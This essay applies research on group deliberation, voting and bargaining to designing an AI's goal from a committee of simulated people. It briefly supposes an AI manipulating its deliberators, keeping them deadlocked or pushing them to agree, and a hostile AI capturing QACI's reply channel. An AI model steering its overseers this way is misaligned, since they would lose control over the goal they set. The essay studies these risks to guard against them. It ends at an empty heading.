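In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado, some from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and some from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). People from each city met in small, like-minded groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

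*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that opinions became more extreme after discussion even when people stated them anonymously, which suggests that they were not just exaggerating to please the group. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Someone who met one of these groups only after the discussion would have found firm, sincere agreement, and might have taken it as a sign that the group was right.

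A parliament of copies of one person is as like-minded as a group can be, but at first the copies have nothing new to tell one another. After studying different things, they would start to polarize, moving further in the direction they already lean. This is because each copy would report what a person with those leanings finds worth reporting.

### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and Titus change their example to show how discussion can fail in the opposite way. Suppose that all three members share only one of the seven facts for A, and that each knows two more that the others don't. Each now has three facts for A and four for B, so all three prefer B. If they pooled what they knew, they would find A ahead by seven to four. A committee should be most valuable here, since no member could find the better option alone.

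To see whether real groups manage this, Stasser and Titus asked university students to choose a student president in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while candidates B and C had four of each. All three also had some neutral points. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the four members together had all eight. In some of these groups, the information favoured B for every member, while in others it favoured B for some members and C for the rest.

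| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial information favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial information split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion made the students with partial information slightly less likely to prefer the best candidate, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

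Probability explains part of the failure. If each of four members has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning a fact they know, the fact has a 76% chance of coming up when all four know it (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76), but only a 30% chance when one does. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, students who had received partial information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, though most of them had already read those points. Even in groups where everyone had read everything, members remembered fewer of the winner's bad points afterwards.

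Groups split between B and C did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to examine the candidates more thoroughly. The seven groups that chose A despite partial information all had at least two members who favoured him from the start. Seven groups is a small sample, but the result suggests a risk for a committee with one utilitarian, one devout Catholic and one moral sceptic. Each would be alone on the questions she understands best, and might need an ally to be heard.

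Groups do seem to decide better when they pool what their members know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on what everybody knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member knew. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes a similar experiment about identifying a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, while groups that included people who knew one another did better when each member had clues of her own. Designers who choose a committee for its variety should therefore probably let the members get to know one another before asking them anything important.

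### Following whoever spoke first

Members can also lose information by deferring to one another. Suppose each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time, and they announce their answers in turn. If the first two give the same answer, a third person with the opposite hunch has two hunches against her own, so she reasonably gives their answer too. Everyone after her does the same. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have given that answer whatever their own hunches were.

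If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start in the same position as the first two. The chance that a long line of people settles on the wrong answer is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. In a secret ballot of 101 such people, the majority would almost never be wrong.

People in these cascades are trying to be right, but others go along with a group they privately think is wrong. *Improving Deliberations by Reducing Misrepresentation effects* (Imbert, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines. Normally, fewer than 1% made mistakes, but when the actors around them all gave the same wrong answer, people repeated it in up to 32% of cases. Experts do this too. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, strongly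 opposed the 1961 invasion of Cuba but stayed silent while others spoke in favour of it.

Imbert and colleagues built a model of this behaviour. In a small example, five people privately rate a proposal from 0 to 1. One gives it 0.6 and the other four give it 0.3, but in public they can only declare "yes", which counts as 0.75, or "no", which counts as 0.25. Each person averages the declarations she has heard so far, averages the result with her own rating, and declares whichever option is closer to that final number.

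The first speaker decides the outcome. If the supporter speaks first, she says yes. The next person's mixture is (0.3 + 0.75)/2 = 0.525, so that person also says yes, as do the remaining three. The committee unanimously approves a proposal that four of its five members oppose. If an opponent speaks first, everyone says no, including the supporter.

Letting people give exact numbers solves the problem in this example. The supporter says 0.6, the next person says 0.45, and the others say about 0.41, 0.39 and 0.38, so four of the five oppose the proposal. Christiano's deliberators already submit a number, which is a small advantage of his construction.

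### One member who dominates

A confident member can have more influence than the rest without speaking first. Suppose three people, A, B and C, each score some outcome, and in every round each replaces their score with a weighted average of all three. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner used repeated averaging like this to model how rational people could reach consensus.

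A is sure of herself. She gives her own score a weight of 0.9 and the others' scores 0.05 each. B and C each give A's score 0.4, their own 0.5 and the other's 0.1. If a, b and c are the scores before a round, the new scores are

a′ = 0.9a + 0.05b + 0.05c
b′ = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.1c
c′ = 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.5c.

The easiest way to follow A's influence is to start her at 1 and the others at 0.

| Rounds of discussion | A's score | B's and C's scores | Average |
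|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A, B and C end in complete agreement on a view that is 80% A's opening view and 10% each of B's and C's. If their errors are independent and equally large, this consensus is only about as accurate as the average of 1.5 people's opening views (1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.5). An equal average of their three opening views, without any discussion, would have been more accurate.

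A's share of the consensus is d/(d + o), where d is the weight that B and C each give A (0.4) and o is the total weight that A gives the other two (0.1). This share depends only on the ratio of d to o. If B and C each gave A a weight of just 0.04 and A gave them 0.01 in total, her share would still be 80%, but the consensus would take longer to form. If A gave the others no weight, any weight they gave her, however small, would eventually bring them to her opening view.

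A weight of 80% for A would be ideal if the variance of her errors were an eighth of the others'. But in the model she gets this weight by listening less than her colleagues do, which is no evidence that she is more accurate.

Confident people do have extra influence in real moral discussions, but they are not always extremists. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* reports experiments with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Participants judged how acceptable a controversial action was, then tried to agree in groups of three. The groups that reached agreement often contained one confident person with a moderate view and others with extreme views and low confidence. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's judgement and seemed to act as mediators. *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020) found that minorities influenced how far a group favoured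 the greater good over moral rules, while majorities had no significant influence. So the designers can't assume that a small committee's judgement will follow the views of its majority.

### Moral dilemmas, alone and together

Groups may also lean towards a particular kind of moral answer. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports research in which small groups considered dilemmas where somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit more people. Members judged each case privately, then together, then privately again. The groups' joint judgements were more utilitarian than members' private ones, meaning that groups more readily accepted harm to a few for the sake of the many.

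Most of the change disappeared when the discussion was over. People agreed to group judgements they did not necessarily accept themselves, and their private views stayed the same, according to the summary of the published article in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021). They were also less stressed after answering as a group. Sharing responsibility may make it easier to approve of something that would feel terrible to approve alone.

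This need not mean that groups care less about moral rules. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a statistical model to separate three possible causes, which were giving more weight to consequences, giving less weight to rules, and being less reluctant to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but did not differ from them on the other two.

Thinking alone about one's reasons seems to have a different effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. If both findings carried over to long deliberation, an AI whose goal came from a committee would be more willing to sacrifice a few people than an AI whose goal came from one of its members.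 Whether they would carry over is very uncertain, since these experiments involve short exercises about imaginary emergencies. But designers who choose a committee only to reduce error might be changing the AI's goal in a way they never considered.

### Discussion that brought opponents closer

The most encouraging evidence comes from an event called America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend and discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Another 844 people who did not attend answered the same questions as the participants at around the same time.

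Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals they considered. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of these. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party's supporters also rated the other's 13 or 14 points warmer on a 100-point scale, while ratings in the comparison group hardly changed.

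Participants often changed their minds because they learned something. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, recounts that in the discussions they heard evidence that these immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. Reading alone is probably not enough to change minds. In earlier events that separated reading from discussion, people who only received information changed their views little, if at all.

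The organizers had designed the weekend to counter the usual causes of polarization. They mixed people at random and gave them briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked. Trained moderators made sure each group heard arguments on both sides, and panels of competing experts answered questions. Nobody had to reach a joint decision or vote by a show of hands, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. Sunstein (2000) regards polarization as a general regularity of group discussion, but had already noted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to the unusual setting.

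These results don't show whether the participants became more accurate. The parties came closer on whether to reduce the number of refugees because both moved in the same direction, rather than towards the middle. Democratic opposition to a reduction rose from 58% to 75%, and Republican opposition rose by more. Someone who thinks the Democrats were right will call this learning, but a critic could say that the briefing papers or the mood of the room favoured one side.

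### Groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents show some of the same tendencies. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, first alone and then in conversations between two or three agents. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six models judged the harm more acceptable in a group than alone. The researchers concluded that the causes differ from those in humans, and relief from stress seems an unlikely explanation for a language model. Reasons based on outcomes may spread better in a written exchange because they are easier to put into words.

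A population can also acquire a bias that its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The agents soon settled on shared names without central direction. Some populations reliably favoured particular names even though agents tested alone had shown no preference, and a small committed minority could overturn an established choice. This makes the worry about catchy ideas spreading through QACI's network of copies more plausible, because testing the user alone might not reveal which ideas would take over.

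The risk grows when agents can choose whom to listen to. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao and colleagues (2025) simulated thousands of agents that formed their own social networks. The agents clustered with others who shared their opinions, and the population polarized. A founder who creates her own colleagues could easily surround herself with people who agree with her, since she would probably enjoy their company.

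Some agents that switch answers after reading others' reasoning probably aren't conforming and would have switched anyway, since copies that only reviewed their own answers improved just as much. But Batra and colleagues found more unanimous mistakes after debate, and a committee is least likely to catch mistakes that all its members make.

### No deadline, no audience and no way out

Unlike a jury, which goes home after a few days, Christiano's deliberators could continue for a million years, with nobody outside to answer to and nowhere else to go. Some of the failures above would fade in those conditions, but others would get worse.

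Unlimited time should help most with facts that only one member knows. If the chances are independent, a fact with a 30% chance of coming up in one meeting has a 97% chance of coming up in at least one of ten meetings. But the students stopped talking once they had chosen a candidate, and a committee that agrees early might do the same. It would need a rule that keeps the discussion open after everyone seems satisfied.

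Cascades of honest deference should also fade. They depend on people stating conclusions without their evidence, and members with plenty of time can ask what an opinion is based on. If the third speaker learned that the first two had only hunches, she could mention her own.

Domination gets worse as discussion continues. In the averaging model, A's influence is 57% after one round and rises towards 80% with further rounds. A real committee might avoid this if its members stopped deferring to A once they noticed her mistakes, but on moral questions they may never get clear proof that she was wrong.

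Polarization probably lasts as well. The members could run out of existing arguments, but people with enough time will invent new ones, mostly for the side they already favour. Sunstein (2009) warns that when a group separates itself from outsiders, its members can dismiss what outsiders think, and nothing then disturbs polarization as they continue to talk. A hypothetical committee is separated from outsiders from the beginning. Its members can remember people who disagreed with them, but those people can't reply to what the committee says.

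Being unable to leave has mixed effects on a group. In ordinary movements, moderates often leave when a group becomes extreme, and those who remain become more extreme without them. The committee would keep its moderates. But its members may have to live with each other for centuries, whereas a juror who annoys the other five has to put up with them only until the verdict. Even someone brave enough to hold out for a week on a jury would be tempted to go along with the rest of the committee.

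QACI is safer in this respect because a member who starts every interval afresh has no old quarrels with the others and owes them no favours. But she can still defer to a note reporting that four colleagues agree, and one-sided notes can still polarize her.

### Better procedures

Members can write down their judgements before any discussion starts. This takes almost no effort, and in QACI the designers could arrange it by sending each member the opening question before she sees anyone else's notes. The committee could then compare its conclusion with those initial judgements. If the conclusion was more extreme than any of them, as in many of the mock juries, the members would have to point to a fact or argument that justified the shift.

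Members should list their facts and reasons as well as their private verdicts, so that items known to only one person are on paper before a favourite emerges. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment recorded their preferences privately before they talked, but still failed to share what they knew.

Imbert and colleagues recommend several rounds of speaking, a random order of speakers, finer-grained opinions and a setting that makes dissent easier. A random order helps only partly, because in the example with four opponents and one supporter, the supporter would still speak first a fifth of the time, and so decide the outcome.

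The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, goes further. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Because nobody knows which answer is a famous colleague's, nobody can defer to her. But anonymity does not make a stubborn person more flexible. Suppose B and C, no longer knowing which score is A's, each give a weight of 0.25 to each of the other two scores, while A still gives the others only 0.1 in total. A's share of the eventual consensus falls only from 80% to 71% (0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71). If the members stop after one round and average their scores, her share is 47%. A committee with unlimited time might therefore do best to spend most of it thinking separately and exchange opinions only a few times.

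Moderators seem to work well over a weekend. More than 90% of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But someone who moderates the same five people for a century will probably develop opinions about them and about the subject. The committee could deal with this by restarting the moderator from a saved state before each session. It could also assign members to argue for particular positions. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups with assigned advocates discussed more information than groups that talked freely. However, members can discuss a fact at length and still give it too little weight.

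The committee could usefully test what changed a member's mind by restarting that member. If B has adopted A's view after fifty years, the committee could give a fresh copy of B the written arguments without names. If the fresh copy isn't convinced, something other than those arguments changed the older B's mind. It may have been pressure from A or an insight that B could not put into words, so the committee should treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than as a veto. The test would also miss a one-sided record, since the fresh copy would read the same selection of arguments that misled the older one.

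An AI could take over some of the mediation. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants in small groups wrote their opinions privately. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and another model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system chose a statement with broad support, collected written criticisms and revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together.

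This arrangement suits a committee whose members can't meet, because they never have to face one another. Nobody speaks first, and critics can respond before the group decides. In QACI, the formula could include a fixed model as another mathematical step between rounds.

But the Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and five people who share a blind spot will readily endorse a statement that contains it. The mediator would also influence every round, which is how small biases become large ones in the averaging model. Designers who used a mediator would have to examine its values almost as carefully as the members' values, and make sure that the AI whose goal is at stake could not alter the mediator.

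## How a divided group produces one utility function

The members of a committee may still disagree after centuries of careful discussion. The AI needs a single goal, so the designers have to choose an aggregation rule in advance, without knowing what the members will disagree about.

### Majorities that go round in circles

The obvious method, majority voting, can produce inconsistent group preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide what the AI should do with uninhabited galaxies. It could fill them with new people, share them among people already alive, or leave them untouched.

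| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Fill | Share | Leave |
| Second choice | Share | Leave | Fill |
| Third choice | Leave | Fill | Share |

Ana and Chloe prefer filling to sharing, Ana and Ben prefer sharing to leaving, and Ben and Chloe prefer leaving to filling. Whichever option the committee picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. No scoring function can represent these majority preferences, because u(fill) > u(share) > u(leave) > u(fill) would require u(fill) to be greater than itself.

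The committee could vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, but the option saved for last always wins. If Ana wants the galaxies filled, she only has to get the others to vote on sharing and leaving first. An AI that obeyed every majority would do even worse, because it would keep replacing sharing with filling, filling with leaving, and leaving with sharing, using up resources each time.

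Cycles are uncommon when there are few options. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. But if people ranked options at random, the chance of a cycle would approach 100% as the number of options grew, and an AI has an enormous number of options.

Discussion can help even if nobody changes sides. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe realized that their disagreement was about how many new people there should be, and each preferred whatever was closest to their own ideal number. Then no cycle could occur, and the middle of their three ideal numbers would beat every alternative.

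Individuals can have circular preferences too. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which one the person takes, or explain the circle and ask again. Offering all three doesn't work for the committee, because Ana, Ben and Chloe would each vote for a different option and tie. Explaining the circle might make them more willing to compromise or toss a coin.

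### Majorities that reject their own reasons

A committee can also contradict itself on a yes-or-no question. Suppose all three members agree that the AI should create happy computer minds if and only if two things are true: computer minds can have feelings, and adding happy minds makes the world better.

| | Computer minds can have feelings | Adding happy minds makes the world better | The AI should create happy computer minds |
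|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even if each member is consistent, a group that votes by majority can accept two reasons and reject the conclusion that follows from them. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives each member the same influence and treats every proposition in the same way.

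The committee could vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, but then the AI would create minds that two of the three members don't want. Or it could vote only on the conclusion. Combining the numbers that Christiano's deliberators submit is like voting on the conclusion, since the numbers don't include reasons. The AI's goal could then be inconsistent in ways that nobody notices. For example, it might protect existing computer minds from pain because a majority thinks they have feelings, yet refuse to create happy ones even though a majority thinks more happy minds would be good.

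J. McKenzie Alexander and Julia Morley reply that List and Pettit's theorem starts from judgements that members have already formed, whereas people who deliberate together revise their judgements before anyone counts them. If Ben convinces Chloe that computer minds can have feelings, she will accept both reasons and the conclusion, and the majority will consistently say yes. The majority will consistently say no if she instead convinces him that they can't.

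So one change of mind is enough to remove the contradiction, but the AI's goal depends on who persuades whom, and a confident member can dominate a discussion without being right. Discussion can also make a consistent committee inconsistent, as when Ana and Ben both accept everything and someone then talks Ben out of the view that adding happy minds is good. Alexander and Morley's reply is a good reason to let members confer before they vote, but the designers still need a rule for whatever disagreement remains.

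### Waiting for everyone to agree

Designers who fear a bad answer more than no answer could require unanimity. If each member independently accepts a sound answer with probability 0.9, three members will all accept it with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Twelve members will all accept it with probability 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, so a group of twelve would reject a sound answer about 72% of the time.

The advantage is that the group rarely accepts an unsound answer. If each member accepts an unsound answer with probability 0.3, the rules compare as follows.

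| Votes needed | Sound answer passes | Unsound answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 12 of 12 | 28% | 0.00005% |
| 9 of 12 | 97% | 0.2% |
| 7 of 12 | 99.9% | 4% |

On these numbers, requiring nine of twelve votes is better in both respects than requiring a unanimous vote from a committee of three. Real members won't be fully independent. If they always accepted or refused together, the twelve would agree on a sound answer 90% of the time, but they would protect against an unsound one no better than a single member would.

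A committee with unlimited time can keep trying to agree. If its attempts were independent, twelve members would agree on at least one of ten sound answers about 96% of the time. But a member who refuses the first answer on principle will probably refuse the other nine for the same reason, so the designers have to decide what the AI should do if the committee never agrees.

In Christiano's construction, U has no value if nobody submits a number, so the designers would have to supply a default. If the default is c and the chance of deadlock is q, the AI expects

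q · c + (1 − q) · (its expected score if the members agree).

As long as the AI can't affect q, the default makes no difference to its choices, and it will act as though the members were certain to agree. But the members may simulate the AI and react to what they see, so its choices could affect q. If the AI expected a score of 0.3 from an agreement and 0.5 from a deadlock, it would have a motive to keep them arguing. A default of 0 removes that motive but gives the AI a reason to push them into agreeing on anything.

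Deadlock is more dangerous in QACI. After skipping invalid replies, Leake and Persson scale up the remaining weights to total 1, so that a reply doesn't count for less because it was hard to find. If the committee never signs a reply, the search may find something else with the right signature. A hostile AI that appeared later in the simulated world could then supply the only valid reply and receive all the weight. If there are no valid replies, the weights stay at zero, and any mistaken matches elsewhere in the universe would determine the AI's goal.

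The members should therefore always send something. Leake describes an AI that outputs a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then stops. A deadlocked committee could send a function that scores an empty command 1 and everything else 0. The members should sign it only in the last few minutes of the week, because the search favours the earliest signed reply, so a fallback signed on Monday would take priority over an agreement signed on Friday.

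In CEV, the AI leaves alone whatever people can't agree about. If their extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, not even on not wanting to die, Arbital advises suspecting that the designers extrapolated them in a silly way. But if the designers tried a dozen definitions until one produced an acceptable result, they might only have found the first one whose flaws they couldn't see.

Whatever the AI does by default when the members disagree will favor some of them over others. If it does nothing, for example, a member who is happy with the world as it is can refuse every proposal until the others give her most of what she wants.

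### Averaging the members' scores

QACI's simplest rule, a weighted average of scoring functions, always produces an answer. It can't produce a cycle, because each option gets a single number. Unlike a majority vote, it also accounts for how strongly people feel.

There is also a theoretical argument for it. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's goal meets the usual standards of rational choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its goal must be a weighted sum of theirs. Designers who want the AI's goal to meet these conditions must therefore give each member a weight, even if they set the weights by voting or bargaining.

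Averaging can favour one-sided plans, however. Suppose Ana and Ben score three plans.

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's plan | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Ben's plan | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The compromise loses even though neither Ana nor Ben hates it, and a tiny difference in weight would decide which of them gets nearly everything. Newberry and Ord make this objection to a similar way of weighing moral theories in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They think a good rule should favor options that every side finds at least fairly acceptable.

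The objection is weaker than it seems. A coin toss between the two one-sided plans is worth 0.55 to both Ana and Ben, so each should prefer it to the compromise. If Ana finds the toss too risky because she dreads Ben's plan, she should have rated his plan below 0.1. If the compromise were worth 0.6 to each, averaging would select it.

A more serious difficulty is that Ana's 0.5 may not mean the same as Ben's. Members who know the rule also have a reason to exaggerate by giving 1 to the plans they like and 0 to everything else. If they all do this, the AI will choose the plan with the most supporters, and the scores will no longer show how strongly people feel.

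### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. They designed it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and does what the parliament would decide. The procedure can also work with real committee members as the delegates.

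Newberry and Ord use a dinner example to show how much the choice of rule matters. Kira can order pork pie, pasta with clams, or lentil curry. She has 40% confidence in a view on which only human welfare matters, which recommends the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% confidence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which recommends the pasta. She has 10% confidence in a view that counts all animals, which recommends the curry. She has the remaining 20% in a view that always forbids eating pork, which permits either the pasta or the curry.

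If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the pasta, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win in a parliament where delegates can make deals. Few delegates like the curry best, but none strongly objects to it, while most strongly object to the pie. A committee of ten people with the same views in the same proportions could likewise reach three different results under three reasonable rules.

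In Newberry and Ord's preferred procedure, delegates first bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group then has something to trade, because its votes give it a real chance of winning. In Ana, Ben and Chloe's dispute, a lottery would give each option a one-third chance. If each person values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, the lottery is worth 0.5 to everyone. All three would therefore vote for a mixed plan worth 0.7 to each, perhaps one that fills some galaxies, shares others and leaves the rest untouched.

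After the bargaining, the option with the most votes wins. The lottery never takes place, so there is no risk of choosing something that almost nobody supports. This works because the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates expect the lottery to happen. They acknowledge that delegates in a real parliament would see through the trick.

A committee of human deliberators is closer to a real parliament in this respect, because its members are unlikely to overlook how the AI counts their votes. They may have unlimited time and a copy of the specification, and they are supposed to know more and think better. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant noticed a dilemma about what the delegates know. Small groups have bargaining power if the delegates believe in the lottery, but if they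 know that the largest group will win, that group has no reason to offer the others anything. The designers could solve this by actually holding the lottery, but they would then have to accept whatever it picked.

### Cederborg's objections

Giving small groups power is dangerous if one of them wants something terrible. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) considered what would happen if all of humanity bargained in this way. Suppose a few fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They really want this and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

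If everyone bargains as though there will be a lottery, the fanatics' votes carry a small chance of the maximum punishment. The others dread this enough to agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics do the same. The lesser punishment can be as horrific as the fanatics like, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years of subjective time.

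In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and gave a simpler version. Suppose 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the AI did nothing, that would be worth 0 to an ordinary person, Heaven would be worth 1, and Hell −100. Choosing a dictator at random would then be worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

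An ordinary person would do slightly better by letting the 1% use all the universe's resources as they pleased, provided they didn't hurt anyone, than by accepting a random choice of dictator. So the 1% could take the entire future by agreeing not to create Hell. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to use a random choice of dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

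Removing the lottery creates the opposite problem. Cederborg points out that even a narrow majority could then do anything to everybody else. Cederborg proposes counting a wish about a person, say Steve, only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to torture Steve would then not count, so he would have no reason to make concessions to them.

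Cederborg has also criticized rules that put everyone's preferences on a common scale before adding them up. One such rule adjusts each person's scores so that everyone's have the same variance. Newberry and Ord mention that earlier research considered it the most promising way to give different moral theories an equal say. But the rule gives great power to anyone who has only one wish.

Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and an ordinary member scores half of them 1 and the other half −1, which makes the variance 1. A fanatic scores one particular horror s and everything else 0. His variance is s²(N − 1)/N², so the rule would set s at about √N. With a million outcomes, the fanatic scores his horror 1,000, while an ordinary member's best and worst outcomes are only 2 apart, so it would take 500 ordinary members to stop him. They can't weight this one horror as heavily as he does because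 they also care about the other 999,999 outcomes. On a committee of twelve, the fanatic could defeat the other eleven if there were only about 500 outcomes.

Leake lists some ideas that might limit this kind of power in QACI. One is to give each scoring function a fixed supply of votes to spread over the options. This doesn't help much by itself. If everyone has 100 votes and there are 100 issues, the fanatic can put all 100 on one issue, and the eleven others have only 11 votes against him if they spread theirs evenly. Another idea is quadratic voting, where casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. The fanatic's 100 credits would then give him only 10 votes on his issue, and he would narrowly lose to the other eleven. He would still beat a committee with only nine other members, unless they expected this and saved some of their credits.

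### One hostile member among twelve

All of humanity certainly includes some people who would enjoy seeing others in Hell, but a committee may not. If 1% of people are hostile, as one commenter's guess about sadism would suggest, a committee of twelve people chosen at random will include at least one hostile person about 11% of the time (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). Hostile people would then have at least a twelfth of the votes instead of a hundredth. How much harm this does depends on the group's decision rule.

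Under majority rule, a single hostile member of a twelve-person committee loses by eleven votes to one. The chance that hostile people would make up a majority is less than one in 100 billion. The greater danger is that seven otherwise decent members might agree on something terrible for the other five, or for people outside the committee.

If the AI does nothing unless all twelve agree, a hostile member can veto Heaven, but he can't impose Hell. The other members won't accept anything worth less than 0 to them, so the most he can take away is the 1 point that Heaven would have added. This protection holds only if nothing terrible happens while the AI is inactive. If a rival laboratory were about to release a dangerous AI, doing nothing might be worth −50, and he could demand much more in return for his consent.

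The result is far worse if the group picks a dictator at random when bargaining fails. With one hostile member among twelve, the lottery is worth (11/12) × 1 − (1/12) × 100 ≈ −7.4 to each of the others, so they would agree to a punishment worth −5. With one hostile member among three, the lottery would be worth about −33. One reader of Cederborg's argument suggested that the same problem would arise with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. If cake is worth 1 to the other four and a hard spanking −10, the lottery is worth −1.2 to each of them, and they would settle for a mild spanking worth −1.

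A smaller committee is less likely to include a hostile person, but gives him more power if it does. If hostile members always bargain as hard as they can, these effects cancel out, and the average result for an ordinary person over many randomly chosen committees is −0.01, whatever the committee's size. She could expect the same result if the designers picked one person at random and gave that person total control. So this form of bargaining removes all the protection against bad individuals that a committee is supposed to provide.

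Averaging has a similar weakness, though it looks safer. Suppose all twelve members honestly score each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Outcome | Worth to each of the eleven | Score from each of the eleven | Score from the hostile member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11.00 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.990 | 0.1 | 10.99 |
| Moderate punishment | −5 | 0.941 | 0.7 | 11.05 |
| Hell | −100 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

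The moderate punishment wins because Hell is so bad that it takes up nearly all of the ordinary members' scale. The punishment is five times as bad as Heaven is good, yet they score it only 0.06 below Heaven. They could protect themselves by exaggerating and scoring the punishment 0, the same as Hell. But the purpose of a value specification is to find out what people value, so a rule that is safe only when decent people misreport their values seems a poor choice.

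Cederborg's remedy would help in principle, because the AI would ignore the wish to punish people who object. But a QACI scoring function gives each action only one number, and nobody can tell which part of that number is about Steve. The members would have to divide their conclusions into wishes about particular people before combining them. Steve is also unlikely to be on the committee. The AI would have to work out what billions of people would approve of to apply the rule to everyone in the extrapolation base, and a small committee was meant to make that unnecessary.

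The designers could more simply drop the highest and lowest scores for each outcome before averaging the rest. This would leave a single hostile member among twelve with almost no influence, but it would do the same to an honest member who was the only one to be right.

### Bargaining that resists threats

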